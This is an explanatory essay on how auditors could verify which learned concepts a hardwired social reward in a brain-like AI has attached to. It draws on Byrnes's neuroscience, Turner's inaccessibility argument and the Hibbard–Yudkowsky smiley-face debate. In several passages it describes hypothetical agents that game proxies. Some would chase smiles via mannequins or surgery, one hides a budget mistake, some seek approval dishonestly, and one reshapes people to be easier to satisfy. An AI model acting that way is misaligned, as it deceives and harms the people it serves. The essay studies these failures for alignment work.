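# Verifying which learned concepts a hardwired social reward has become attached to

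## Background: fixed rewards, learned concepts and what there is to verify

Some AI safety researchers propose giving artificial agents social motives in much the way that, on one theory, people acquire them. Programmers would write a small, fixed reward circuit, and the agent would learn everything else from experience. The circuit would have to respond to concepts the agent had formed for itself, such as another person's pleasure or approval. Suppose a company builds such an agent and intends it to find people's pleasure rewarding. After months of training, the agent behaves warmly, the people around it smile often, and its reward rises when they do. Before relying on the agent, the company needs to determine whether the reward responds to pleasure or to smiles.

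A smile is a cue, an observable sign of a mental state, as is a compliment or a warm tone of voice. The mental state that a cue ordinarily indicates is its referent, which for a smile is pleasure. The company needs to establish the reward's attachment, meaning its learned dependence on particular concepts inside the agent. As long as smiles and pleasure occur together, an agent attached to smiles and an agent attached to pleasure collect the same rewards and may behave identically. Their rewards would differ when a waiter smiles at a rude customer without feeling pleasure, or if the agent discovered a way to make people smile without pleasing them.

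A hardwired social reward becomes attached to learned concepts during training, in a part of the agent that the programmers did not design in detail. Reading the source code will therefore not show which concepts those are.

### The two subsystems

The proposal rests on a theory of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. In *Two Subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they have to learn before they are useful. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume has to learn first, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem. Its outputs are random at first and improve within the animal's lifetime.

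The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which the genome specifies in advance. It contains a long list of rules for particular situations, which Byrnes compares to the part of a tax program that attaches one form for California and another for large ledgers. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to under-nourishment by creating a sensation of hunger, reducing fertility and rewarding the cortex for getting food.

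The Steering Subsystem issues rewards as one of its main jobs. Byrnes argues that squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery but learn different skills, partly because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a human's rewards social standing. Similarly, one learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on the data and reward its programmers supply.

Two components of the Learning Subsystem matter for an audit. The world model is the agent's store of concepts and predictions. It might hold the fact that tyres are usually black, the look of a certain colleague's face, and what usually follows her frown. Thought assessors are small supervised learners that read the world model and predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. For example, a person's assessor for cringing learns to fire at the thought "my stomach is getting punched". Asterisk's *The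 Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that an assessor starts with connections from many neurons, keeps those that improve its predictions and weakens the others. Its predictions are corrected by the ground-truth signal, which is the signal that actually arrives from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

One assessor predicts reward itself. It acts as a value function, the reinforcement learning term for a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. Reward and value are easy to confuse. Tasting sugar triggers a reward, whereas the thought of walking to the bakery has value because such walks have led to cake before. A brain-like agent would be an AI with a world model learned from scratch, assessors that score imagined plans, and a hand-written reward function that trains the assessors.

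### Why nobody can point to the concept in advance

In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes (2022, revised 2025) uses an example to show why it is hard to explain how activity in a learned world model comes to trigger a fixed circuit. An acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks the listener is stupid, and the remark stings. On Byrnes's theory, the sting comes from an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that underlies the wish to be liked and admired. The listener's understanding of the remark, however, is a pattern of activity in the cortex, and it draws on concepts of Rita, of politics and of what people imply that he learned during his life.

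Byrnes argues that the genome cannot specify a connection from "Rita thinks I'm stupid" to the circuit, since it contains no record of which neurons will represent Rita. Saying that the brain learns the connection is not enough either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks its guesses as right or wrong, and we would still have to explain where the brain gets that signal. He calls this a symbol grounding problem. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who used it for the broader question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world.

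The programmer of an artificial agent faces the same problem as the genome. As Byrnes (revised 2026) explains in *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain*, the goals that people want an AGI to have involve abstract concepts inside a huge unlabelled data structure, and early in training those concepts may not exist at all. The world model will eventually contain some representation of "she is pleased with me", but when the programmer writes the reward function, there is no address for it to refer to.

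The solution is to use a crude detector to train a learned assessor. Byrnes applies this to baby geese, which imprint on something between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then follow it. He supposes that a simple image processor in the gosling's Steering Subsystem detects something roughly mother-like and sends a ground-truth signal to a dedicated assessor, which he labels MOMMY. The assessor adjusts until it responds strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the critical period ends, the corrections stop and the assessor keeps its settings permanently. From then on, the fixed circuit can reward closeness to anything that activates the MOMMY assessor. That is nearly always the mother, but goslings separated from her have imprinted on boots and boxes.

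Byrnes offers this as an exercise in thinking about the algorithms and admits he has not read deeply in the literature on imprinting. Imprinting on boots is a real finding, whatever the mechanism, and it shows a hardwired social response attaching to the wrong thing because a cue stood in for the referent during learning. For human social feelings, he proposes a less crude source of signals, involving a brief involuntary echo of what another person feels.

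Other work supports the idea that an innate cue can teach a more sophisticated concept. In a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, described in Asterisk, an infant's inborn detector for one object moving another supplies training labels for "hand". Once the model can identify hands, it can learn the direction of a person's gaze, because an inborn face detector finds the eyes and people tend to look towards hands. Each step depends on a regularity that usually holds.

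### Turner's inaccessibility argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a related conclusion by reasoning from AI to biology in *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022). Engineers who want an AI to value trees cannot write, before training, a function that queries the trained network and counts the trees it represents as existing, because they cannot yet know which learned circuits will encode "tree" or how. Turner argues that the same obstacle applies to the genome and "death". The genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when and only when a person thinks about death, so it cannot attach fear directly to that thought. He extends the argument to thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner and about another person's higher status.

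Sensory signals originate at predictable places, such as the cells of the retina, so the genome could connect a detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger reward.

Turner sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must hold. The genome may have found a way to reach learned concepts that AI designers could copy, or one that they cannot. Or it may not directly address most of the interesting contents of human thought, and values such as caring about others arise indirectly, from simpler rewards and a learning process. He favours the third. He first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had built a workaround for detecting thoughts about other people. His estimate of the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events later rose to about 8%, after a conversation with Richard Ngo, and then fell to 3%.

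Several commenters thought this far too low. One pointed out that evolution had built elaborate control systems for hunger and danger long before the cortex, and argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting those systems' signals, which ties new concepts to the old circuits from the beginning. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Another commenter imagined the genome carrying the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain had formed, connecting whichever neuron responded to them most. Turner answered that such schemes sound plausible but mostly fail when people try them.

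Both sides of this disagreement accept that hardwired detectors can influence what an animal learns to care about, but they differ over whether this ever amounts to locating the concept. The two views have similar practical consequences for someone checking an artificial agent, because on either view the reward reaches its referent through cues or examples, which leave room for error. For example, ten pictures of pleased, smiling people would pick out a neuron for smiles as readily as a neuron for pleasure. One of Turner's critics, who believes that the genome did solve the problem with rough innate detectors, says that the solution works only when the early environment is sufficiently normal. The failures this critic lists include chicks imprinting on a human or a glider.

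### How well supported the theory is

Byrnes prefaces his chapter *Big Picture of Motivation* with a notice that it describes what he currently believes, not a neuroscience consensus. Asterisk's sympathetic article calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

Some neuroscientists have adopted the division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases of every cell type in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. That fits a learning system that grows by repeating a few modules and a steering system that grows by adding special-purpose circuits. The evidence is only suggestive. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it credits Byrnes with inspiring the concept, so it is not an independent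 discovery of the division. The variety of cell types also does not show whether the cortex starts life with any concepts in place.

Byrnes, like Chen and Macosko, divides the brain into two subsystems by what the parts compute, not by when they evolved. They hold that both subsystems are equally ancient, with precursors of each in the earliest vertebrates. This answers the complaint that the division revives the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s which stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that the triune theory is wrong.

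A much more serious objection is that the cortex does not learn from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that it comes with evolved modules. If they are right, and if a module for recognising people sits in a predictable place, the genome could connect rewards to it, which would solve much of the grounding problem. Scientific American's *Born Ready* reports some supporting evidence: experiments using touch or sound show that people blind from birth have brain regions that respond selectively to faces and scenes. This is also a problem for Turner's argument that blind people's concept of a person must lie somewhere quite different from sighted people's, so that a circuit checking a fixed location would miss it.

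The reply is that an inborn layout is not an inborn concept. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for innate wiring between regions, innate learning rules and learning in the womb. The neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone, also quoted in Scientific American, thinks that animals are born with maps of the visual field and become selective for faces by seeing them. Monkeys that her group raised without sight of faces did not develop this selectivity. To explain face detection in newborns, *Learning to See* (Bednar, 2002) uses a computational model in which spontaneous activity in the developing visual system acts as training data provided by the genes. None of this rules out some innate concepts in the cortex, and researchers still disagree about faces.

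The dispute matters less for an artificial agent. A network that starts from random weights learns from scratch, whether or not the cortex does, so its engineer faces the full grounding problem.

No such agent exists to audit. Asterisk notes that developers train today's language models quite differently, and that model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a learned model of its world, is used mainly in games and robotics. Yann LeCun's proposed route to general AI overlaps with this architecture, and Beren Millidge is among the few other researchers who have connected it to alignment. In the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes argues that people should plan for any plausible path to AGI, and he considers this one very likely. He does not expect developers to include human-like social rewards by default. Somebody would first have to work out how those rewards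 work in people and then persuade developers to build them in. For now, experiments on language models, small reinforcement-learning agents, animals and people are relevant to the company's question only by analogy.

### Three objects of verification

If the company had this agent, its auditors could examine the inputs to the fixed circuit, the learned responses of the thought assessors, or the agent's resulting goals and plans. They could easily mistake a reassuring result about one of these for a reassuring result about the others.

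The inputs are the easiest part to verify. Auditors can read the hand-written circuit, list the detectors and assessors that feed it, and log the values that arrive. A commenter on *The Heritability of Human Values*, a critique of the school of thought that Turner helped to found, guesses that describing the human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. A careful reader could get through thousands of lines. The auditors might well confirm that an input named "other person's pleasure" feeds the reward and that the reward rises with it, as the specification requires. But the programmers named the input for what they intended it to carry, which may differ from what it does carry.

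What a thought assessor's output represents depends on what the assessor has learned. After training, it may track pleasure, upturned mouths or the sound of laughter. Suppose a gosling is following a boot. On Byrnes's sketch, its fixed circuit works perfectly, because it rewards closeness to whatever excites the MOMMY assessor and receives that assessor's output without a fault. An inspector would discover the mistake only by examining what the assessor responds to.

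Even if the auditors establish that the assessor tracks real pleasure and displeasure in every case they can devise, they still do not know what the agent will try to do. Byrnes separates innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which emerge from the drives together with everything the agent has learned. In his account of empathy, one feeling can support opposite plans. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant may try to help, or may shut the sufferer out, as happens in compassion fatigue. An agent that reads displeasure with perfect accuracy could likewise learn to avoid unhappy people.

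Inferring what is rewarded from an agent's behaviour is no more reliable. Byrnes observes that a knowledgeable agent may seek out new information without any innate curiosity, because it has learned that information is useful. An agent could likewise work hard to please people because it has learned that pleasing them is useful, even if no reward is attached to their pleasure, and the company would still see the warm behaviour it had hoped for.

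## Mapping how the reward circuit reaches another person's feelings

A gosling's fixed circuit needs only a crude picture of its mother, but a reward for another person's pleasure is harder to build because pleasure has no particular look and the Steering Subsystem has no sense organ that detects it in someone else. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024, revised 2026) proposes that the brain solves this by learning which of its concepts go with its own pleasure or distress, then reading those same concepts for a fraction of a second while its attention is on another person.

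Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his account proceeds. He regards the innate detectors and thought assessors as "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the later steps on attention and empathy. The social circuits he builds from these parts are more speculative, and he calls them oversimplified at best. He is still revising the account. A preprint edition of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* came out in late May 2026, days after he rewrote the steps on attention and empathy to fix what he described as errors and muddled thinking.

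### Innate detectors, for spiders and for people

According to Byrnes, when a large spider runs across a basement floor, a circuit in the brainstem responds to a simple pattern of blobs and motion and sets off innate reactions, including a jump in physiological arousal. He tentatively places this circuit in the superior colliculus, which Asterisk describes as a separate and mostly innate visual system that serves the Steering Subsystem. The circuit also fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, misses a venomous spider that sits still, and does not improve as the person learns more about spiders.

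Byrnes thinks that nearly all animals have similar detectors for their own species. In people, these would respond to faces, gait, voices and touch. He reasons that animals mate with, fight, nurse and herd with their own kind, so they must have some innate way to recognise it. This is good evidence that some sort of detector exists, but it does not show where the detectors are or which features trigger them. Byrnes suggests that it would help to locate the brain's innate face detector, trace the neurons it sends signals to, and study those one by one.

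All these detectors trigger the same reaction. Byrnes first called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). In April 2026 he renamed it the social attention reflex, by analogy with the startle reflex, because he now saw it as a fast, involuntary event.

The detectors determine when the system will look for a feeling and in whom, but none of them senses pleasure. One commenter suggested that evolution instead gave people a direct, unconscious response to facial expressions. Byrnes doubts this because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, although he cites no study. He adds that if fleeting expressions set off innate reactions many times a day, people would become good at noticing those expressions, as they are at noticing pokes and sudden noises.

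In an artificial agent, the programmers would control this step almost completely. They could log every firing together with the image or sound that caused it. But Byrnes expects them to build the detectors with conventional machine learning, so they might not be able to read how the detectors work. Freezing a trained face classifier stops it from changing, but auditors can't tell from its source code whether it fires at dolls, photographs or people in masks, so they would have to test it on examples.

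### From seeing a spider to thinking of one

People also become nervous when someone tells them a spider is behind them. A brainstem detector cannot respond to a sentence, so Byrnes attributes this reaction to a thought assessor that learns to predict arousal. After a few encounters with spiders, the word "spider" or the thought of a web will raise the prediction.

The prediction can trigger the reaction by itself, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. In this mode the assessor's output is treated as the ground truth, so there is no error for the assessor to learn from. A useful log would therefore record whether each reaction came from a detector or from the assessor's own prediction.

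Byrnes (2025) explains in *Social drives 1* why the assessor has to come before the reward. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, a person could feel better by closing his eyes, and would learn to do so. Because the assessor feeds into the reward calculation, the belief that a spider is nearby remains punishing with the eyes shut. For the same reason, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment can be rewarded at that moment.

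The reward function's hand-written rules stay fixed, but learned weights supply some of their inputs. An auditor trying to reproduce a reward that the agent received in March would therefore need the assessors and the world model as they stood then, as well as the source code.

An exchange in the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* shows how an assessor becomes attached to one concept and not another. A reader asked whether someone who saw a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement would come to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes agreed that the person would, very slightly, because the bike, the basement and the lighting would all serve as weak evidence of danger for the assessor. Seeing five spiders on five bikes in different places would produce a noticeable fear of bikes, and a series of uneventful encounters with bikes would remove it.

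On this view, which concepts the reward attaches to depends on which ones have coincided with it, and what the agent was attending to at the time limits the possible concepts. To reconstruct that history, auditors would need the assessor's input weights and a record of which concepts were active at each update.

### How the agent labels its own feelings

When the spider appears, an orienting reflex turns the eyes towards it and draws attention to what they see. Byrnes argues that this changes the flow of information in the cortex. A daydreaming person can picture a dress while looking at a swamp, but once he pays attention to the scene, his visual concepts must match the input from his eyes. Byrnes claims that the Steering Subsystem can impose or release this requirement, and that it can also change an assessor's learning rate, which is how much each error changes its connections.

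Byrnes applies the same idea to interoception, the sense of one's own bodily state, in which he includes pain and temperature. The world model forms unlabelled concepts of the agent's own feelings. One kind of assessor reads only those concepts and learns only while the agent is attending to its own body. If the ground-truth signal is pleasure, this assessor finds whichever concept goes with the agent's own pleasure. He calls it an interoceptive concept finder and compares it to a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a neural network's internal activity.

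Reading a novel shows why the learning has to stop at other times. A reader following an enraged character has the concept of rage active in his mind, but his own body may be calm or only mildly angry. If the assessor kept learning, this mismatch would weaken the link between the concept of rage and the bodily state of rage.

The brain can have several assessors for the same signal. In an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines a tyrannical boss, Zoe, whose conversations with an employee are often stressful. An assessor that reads visual concepts learns to predict the employee's stress whenever Zoe approaches. A second assessor, the concept finder, doesn't respond to that pattern but does respond when Zoe herself seems stressed. In an artificial agent, both assessors might be labeled "arousal". If a programmer connected the wrong one to the social reward,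 the agent would treat its own stress as Zoe's.

The neuroscientific evidence here is limited. Byrnes suggests that acetylcholine may help control attention, and he lists several ways a brain might switch off learning, but he does not claim to know which it uses. He also does not know where the concept finder is, though he guesses the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex and names three other candidates. He argues that such an arrangement would work and that brains have suitable parts. This is weak evidence that human brains contain the arrangement, but an engineer could build it either way.

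### Reading a feeling as someone else's

The social attention reflex briefly disconnects the feeling concepts from bodily input, so they settle into whatever state best fits the rest of the agent's thoughts. The orienting reflex has just filled those thoughts with another person. If Zoe looks stressed, the agent's concept of stress becomes active and the concept finder responds. A gate that opens only during the social attention reflex passes this response to the Steering Subsystem, which treats it as Zoe's feeling.

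Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he warns that even this phrase may be an overstatement. Zoe's appearance only has to imply the concept of stress in the observer's world model. The observer does not have to take her perspective or feel her stress in his own body.

In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes traces the route from a smile to a pleasure signal:

1. The world model groups the agent's own bodily sensations into a concept of pleasure.
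2. The agent notices that it smiles when it feels pleasure, and the world model associates the two concepts.
3. While the agent attends to its own body, the assessor learns that the pleasure concept goes with the innate pleasure signal.
4. Later the agent sees someone else smile. The smile concept weakly activates the pleasure concept, and that weakly activates the assessor. The learning rate is zero at that moment, so the agent's own lack of pleasure does not undo the link.

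The agent learns the two links in this route in different ways. The assessor links the pleasure concept to the pleasure signal, and the agent's own states correct it. The world model links smiles to pleasure by learning what predicts what. The agent never receives a signal of how the other person actually feels. If it misreads the waiter's smile as pleasure, it will receive a reward even if its assessor has found exactly the right concept, because the error is in the world model's inference.

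An agent that knows the smile is forced should do better, but this depends on whether the knowledge stops the pleasure concept from activating. One commenter argued that the associations would have to be very exact, because otherwise people would reward themselves all day by telling themselves that their friends were happy. Byrnes replied that evidence constrains what people can think. Someone who knows that Sally is unhappy basically can't think that she is happy, at least not directly, although motivated reasoning sometimes leads them to that thought eventually.

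He also believes that wanting to think Sally is happy does not activate the same concepts as believing that she is happy. He declined to explain why, because doing so would involve details of brain algorithms that he does not want to discuss publicly. The published account therefore lacks an explanation that matters a great deal to an auditor.

The mechanism also limits what a social reward can respond to. Byrnes argues that the Steering Subsystem can use another person's apparent feelings but not what she sees or thinks. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, for example, no innate circuit can use that fact. A person's considered judgement of the agent's work would therefore affect the reward only through the feeling that seemed to accompany it. A company that wanted its agent to value considered approval would be starting from a signal of momentary pleasure.

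### One circuit, two social rewards

Byrnes combines these parts into what he calls the compassion / spite circuit. He draws it as a diagram and gives no equation, but a rough version would be:

reward = gate × friend-or-enemy × arousal × apparent pleasure

Apparent pleasure is the concept finder's output, which is negative for displeasure. The gate is 1 during the social attention reflex and 0 otherwise. Arousal is the brief jump in the observer's own alertness when he recognises the person, and it measures how much the encounter matters to him. An employee may feel equally warm towards his neighbour and his boss, yet react far more strongly to the boss's mood.

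The friend-or-enemy parameter sets the sign of the reward from another person's feelings. When it is positive, her pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant, which produces compassion. A negative value reverses both effects and produces spite. Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets this parameter, but he suggests that someone drifts towards "friend" when thoughts of her coincide with good things, such as food when one is hungry. Assessors would then carry the setting over to later meetings. An auditor who found the parameter in the code would still have to determine the value the agent had learned for each person it knew.

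Byrnes cites two experiments on rats. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats help other rats through their choice of arm in a T-shaped maze. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats free others from restraints, but only those they feel friendly towards, which fits a friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes concedes that neither result requires empathetic simulation, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The experiments therefore don't show whether the reward depends on empathetic simulation or is attached to a cue, and an auditor would have the same question about an artificial agent. Byrnes also knows of no evidence that rats make flexible plans to harm rats they hate, and he says they may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

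Recordings by Clayton and colleagues (2004) show that activity in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that Byrnes considers the main controller of arousal, rises and falls within half a second. That is fast enough for his theory, but it does not show that arousal multiplies sympathy.

We can trace the whole chain through one example. Zoe, now a colleague whom Tom likes and respects, finishes reading a report he wrote. She turns, meets his eye and smiles with pleasure.

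As Zoe turns towards Tom, his face detector fires, as it would even if she wore sunglasses, and so does his eye contact detector. The social attention reflex draws his eyes and thoughts to Zoe and away from his own body. His world model recognises her, interprets her expression and perhaps connects it with the report. The pleasure concept becomes active, the concept finder responds without learning from the moment, and the gate lets the signal through. Tom regards Zoe as a friend and the encounter matters to him, so the reward is positive and fairly large. Reinforcement learning then gives credit to the thoughts that were active just before the reward. After enough such episodes, the idea of Zoe being pleased with his work becomes attractive in itself.

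At the moment of eye contact, Zoe is almost certainly thinking about Tom. Much the same is true when someone walks up and says "hey". Byrnes argues that the circuit fires most strongly on just these occasions, so its rewards tend to coincide with people having good feelings about the observer. This is Approval Reward, and on his account it requires no additional parts. If Tom had instead noticed Zoe laughing on the telephone, the same circuit would have produced Sympathy Reward. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four streams:

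| | She is thinking about the observer | She is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: wanting her to like and admire him | Sympathy Reward: wanting her to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight with her | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting her to suffer |

Approval and sympathy are names for different groups of occasions on which one circuit fires, so someone inspecting the code would not find a separate circuit for each. The balance between the two depends partly on how sensitive the detectors are. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. She would end up caring a lot about being admired and less about how others feel.

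He predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will show more status-seeking relative to compassion, but he has not checked this. This implies that the threshold set in one detector could alter an artificial agent's motives. Auditors would want to know whether the person was attending to the agent at the time of each social reward.

The formula also helps explain why a social reward may fail to respond to suffering. Byrnes lists five ways this happens. The gate stays shut if the observer isn't thinking about the sufferer, or if he attends to her without triggering the reflex, for example by looking at her deformities instead of her face. Seeing her as an enemy reverses the sign, and seeing her as unimportant shrinks the arousal term. He may also believe that she is doing well when she is not.

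Sympathy makes suffering unpleasant to notice, so the observer has an incentive to bring about any of these conditions. One commenter asked why the brain does not unlearn whatever leads to the painful thought. Byrnes answered that prediction, not reward, shapes the world model, so people cannot delete a belief because it hurts. They can still look away, so a company whose agent rarely registered displeasure in others would need separate logs of the gate, the sign, the arousal and the apparent feeling to find out whether people were content or the agent had stopped looking.

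### Building the circuit into an artificial agent

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) moves from brains to source code and describes three ingredients for an artificial version of these drives. He presents the ideas as new and in great need of scrutiny.

The first ingredient is a set of concepts for human emotions, with labels that the reward code can use. Byrnes considers three ways to obtain it:

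- **Copy the biology.** The agent has human-like emotions of its own, and an interoceptive concept finder labels them as it would in a brain.
- **Label the concepts by interpretability.** The agent watches people, on YouTube for example, and forms concepts that help it predict what they will do. The programmers then search the trained network for the concepts that correspond to emotions and attach the labels themselves.
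- **Hand-craft the concepts.** The programmers write this part of the world model in advance, as many evolutionary psychologists think the genome does.

Byrnes suspects that the hand-crafted option is incoherent. Listing emotions is easy, but connecting each one to faces, voices and situations is hard, and the agent has to learn those connections.

Copying the biology raises a different problem, because the agent would use its own feelings to recognise other people's. Programmers may reasonably want to leave out spite, but an agent that has never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. Byrnes considers including such emotions at very low levels, or only during training.

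He currently leans towards interpretability, though he does not argue for it at length. It avoids both of these problems, since programmers can label a concept of spite in an agent that has never been spiteful. He has two reservations. Programmers would face a dilemma about whether to keep updating the labels as the agent learns, and another part of his plan, in which the agent comes to take pride in honesty, may require it to have human-like emotions after all. Any of the three options would benefit from a detailed working model of human emotion, which nobody has yet.

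The choice changes what auditors would inspect. If the programmers copied the biology, the attachment would depend on the agent's experience of its own states, and auditors would inspect a training log. If the programmers labelled the concepts by hand, the attachment would depend on their decision, and they could record which concept they chose, what they tested it on and which similar concepts they rejected. But an agent that learned from videos would have seen displays of emotion, so the programmers would have to make sure they had labelled the feeling and not the display.

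The second ingredient makes the agent use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Byrnes sees no plausible alternative to the biological method, in which detectors direct the agent's attention to a person and her feelings. He would probably add a small reward for paying attention to people. The detectors in humans seem to respond to charismatic animals too, but he would tune the artificial ones to people and rely on people's wish to see animals treated well. An overly broad detector could lead the agent to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, and an overly narrow one could leave it indifferent to some people.

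The third ingredient connects the concepts to reward. Watching videos can train Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people on the screen are not thinking about the agent. Approval Reward requires live conversation, in which someone gives the agent a problem and is pleased with the answer. The programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts. An agent rewarded for approval may also seek it dishonestly.

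Programmers would still have to choose two settings in fixed code. They could keep the friend-or-enemy parameter permanently positive, which would remove both spiteful streams. Byrnes does not think the agent would need spite to oppose bullies, since sympathy for their victims and ordinary planning would be enough. Programmers would also have to set the strength of Sympathy Reward. If it were too strong, the agent might impose pleasure on people against their wishes, and if it were too weak, it would have no effect. Byrnes expects a usable range between these extremes but does not know where it lies.

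### An inspection map

The map below traces the signal from the senses to the agent's motives, both in the biological design and in the version where programmers label the concepts.

| Step | Fixed or learned | What decides the attachment | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person detectors | Frozen classifiers | The examples and thresholds the programmers chose | Each firing, with its image or sound |
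| 2. Social attention reflex and gate | Fixed rule, plus an assessor that extends it to absent people | Who or what the agent reacts to as a person | When the gate opened, and whether a detector or the assessor opened it |
| 3. Feeling concepts | Learned weights in the world model | The agent's own states, or the people it watched | Dated copies of the world model |
| 4. Inference from signs to feelings | Learned weights in the world model | Which signs and situations went with the feeling in training | The signs present, the concept's activity and independent evidence of how the person felt |
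| 5. Label on the feeling concept | Learned weights in a concept finder, or an address the programmers selected | Coincidence with the agent's own signal, or the programmers' judgement | Each update with its learning rate and focus of attention, or the evidence for the selection |
| 6. Friend-or-enemy parameter | A fixed positive value, or learned for each person | Innate rules and past experience of that person | Its value at every social reward |
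| 7. Arousal | Innate triggers and learned weights | How important the agent has learned that the person is | Its size and timing |
| 8. Reward calculation | Fixed code | The signs, strengths and connections in the code | Every term separately, as well as the total |
| 9. Resulting desires | Learned weights in the value function | The thoughts active just before each reward | Those thoughts, and whether the person was attending to the agent |

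## Listing the rival concepts: smiles, flattery and other proxies

Auditors can see from a log of gates and assessors when the agent received a social reward. To work out what the reward was for, they need a list of candidate concepts, because they can test only for concepts somebody has thought of. The argument over what belongs on that list began with a 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness. The objection was that the machines would pursue tiny smiling faces instead.

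### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines emotions instead of laws of robotics, because a super-intelligent machine might search the laws for loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

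Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever child needs her most. He also warned that a machine that enjoyed human company might force itself on people who would rather be alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people want its company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a machine, as would quintillions of microscopic mannequins, and that the machine would appear to work until it had the physical means to replace people. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind learns a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life,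 freedom and friends, and unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He gave the example of a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later values her much more richly. He also wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, circulated as a draft in 2006, and asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored his 2004 revision, in which the machine would keep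 learning to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce that learning.

In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine does not review its own code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody has a chance to correct it for counting them as smiles. Once it is powerful, it can make enough of them to outnumber the programmers' frowns. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that even a perfect smile recogniser would not help, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. He thought the 2004 revision would lead the machine to make things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

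Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence's world model could distinguish a smiley-face from a person, but the reward depends on whichever recogniser feeds the reward circuit. An agent could therefore find a smiley-face rewarding even if it knew that the face had no feelings, much as a person can enjoy a sweetener knowing it contains no sugar. Hibbard's remark about his wife is a better reply, because it describes a simple reward that did develop into care for a person.

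In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake. By 2008 he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he now accepted that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley-face argument wrong, and moot after this admission. His concession suggests that an audit needs to test more than the contrast between smiles and happiness, since a reward can attach to something much closer to happiness than a smile and still have terrible results.

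### Six candidates, from the smile to informed approval

Suppose the agent has prepared a budget for Zoe. She reads it, smiles and says it is excellent. Later the agent notices a mistake in the budget that she won't discover for months. Its next action depends on which part of her reaction the reward has attached to.

**Visible smiles.** A smile shows up directly in the agent's sensor data, and a simple classifier can detect it before the world model contains any concept of pleasure. It also appears at the moment of reward, so a learning algorithm can easily credit it. Zoe has already smiled, so an agent attached to smiles gains nothing by mentioning the mistake. A weak agent of this kind would tell jokes and seem cheerful. A capable one would look for the easiest way to get smiles, which might be photographs, mannequins or surgery.

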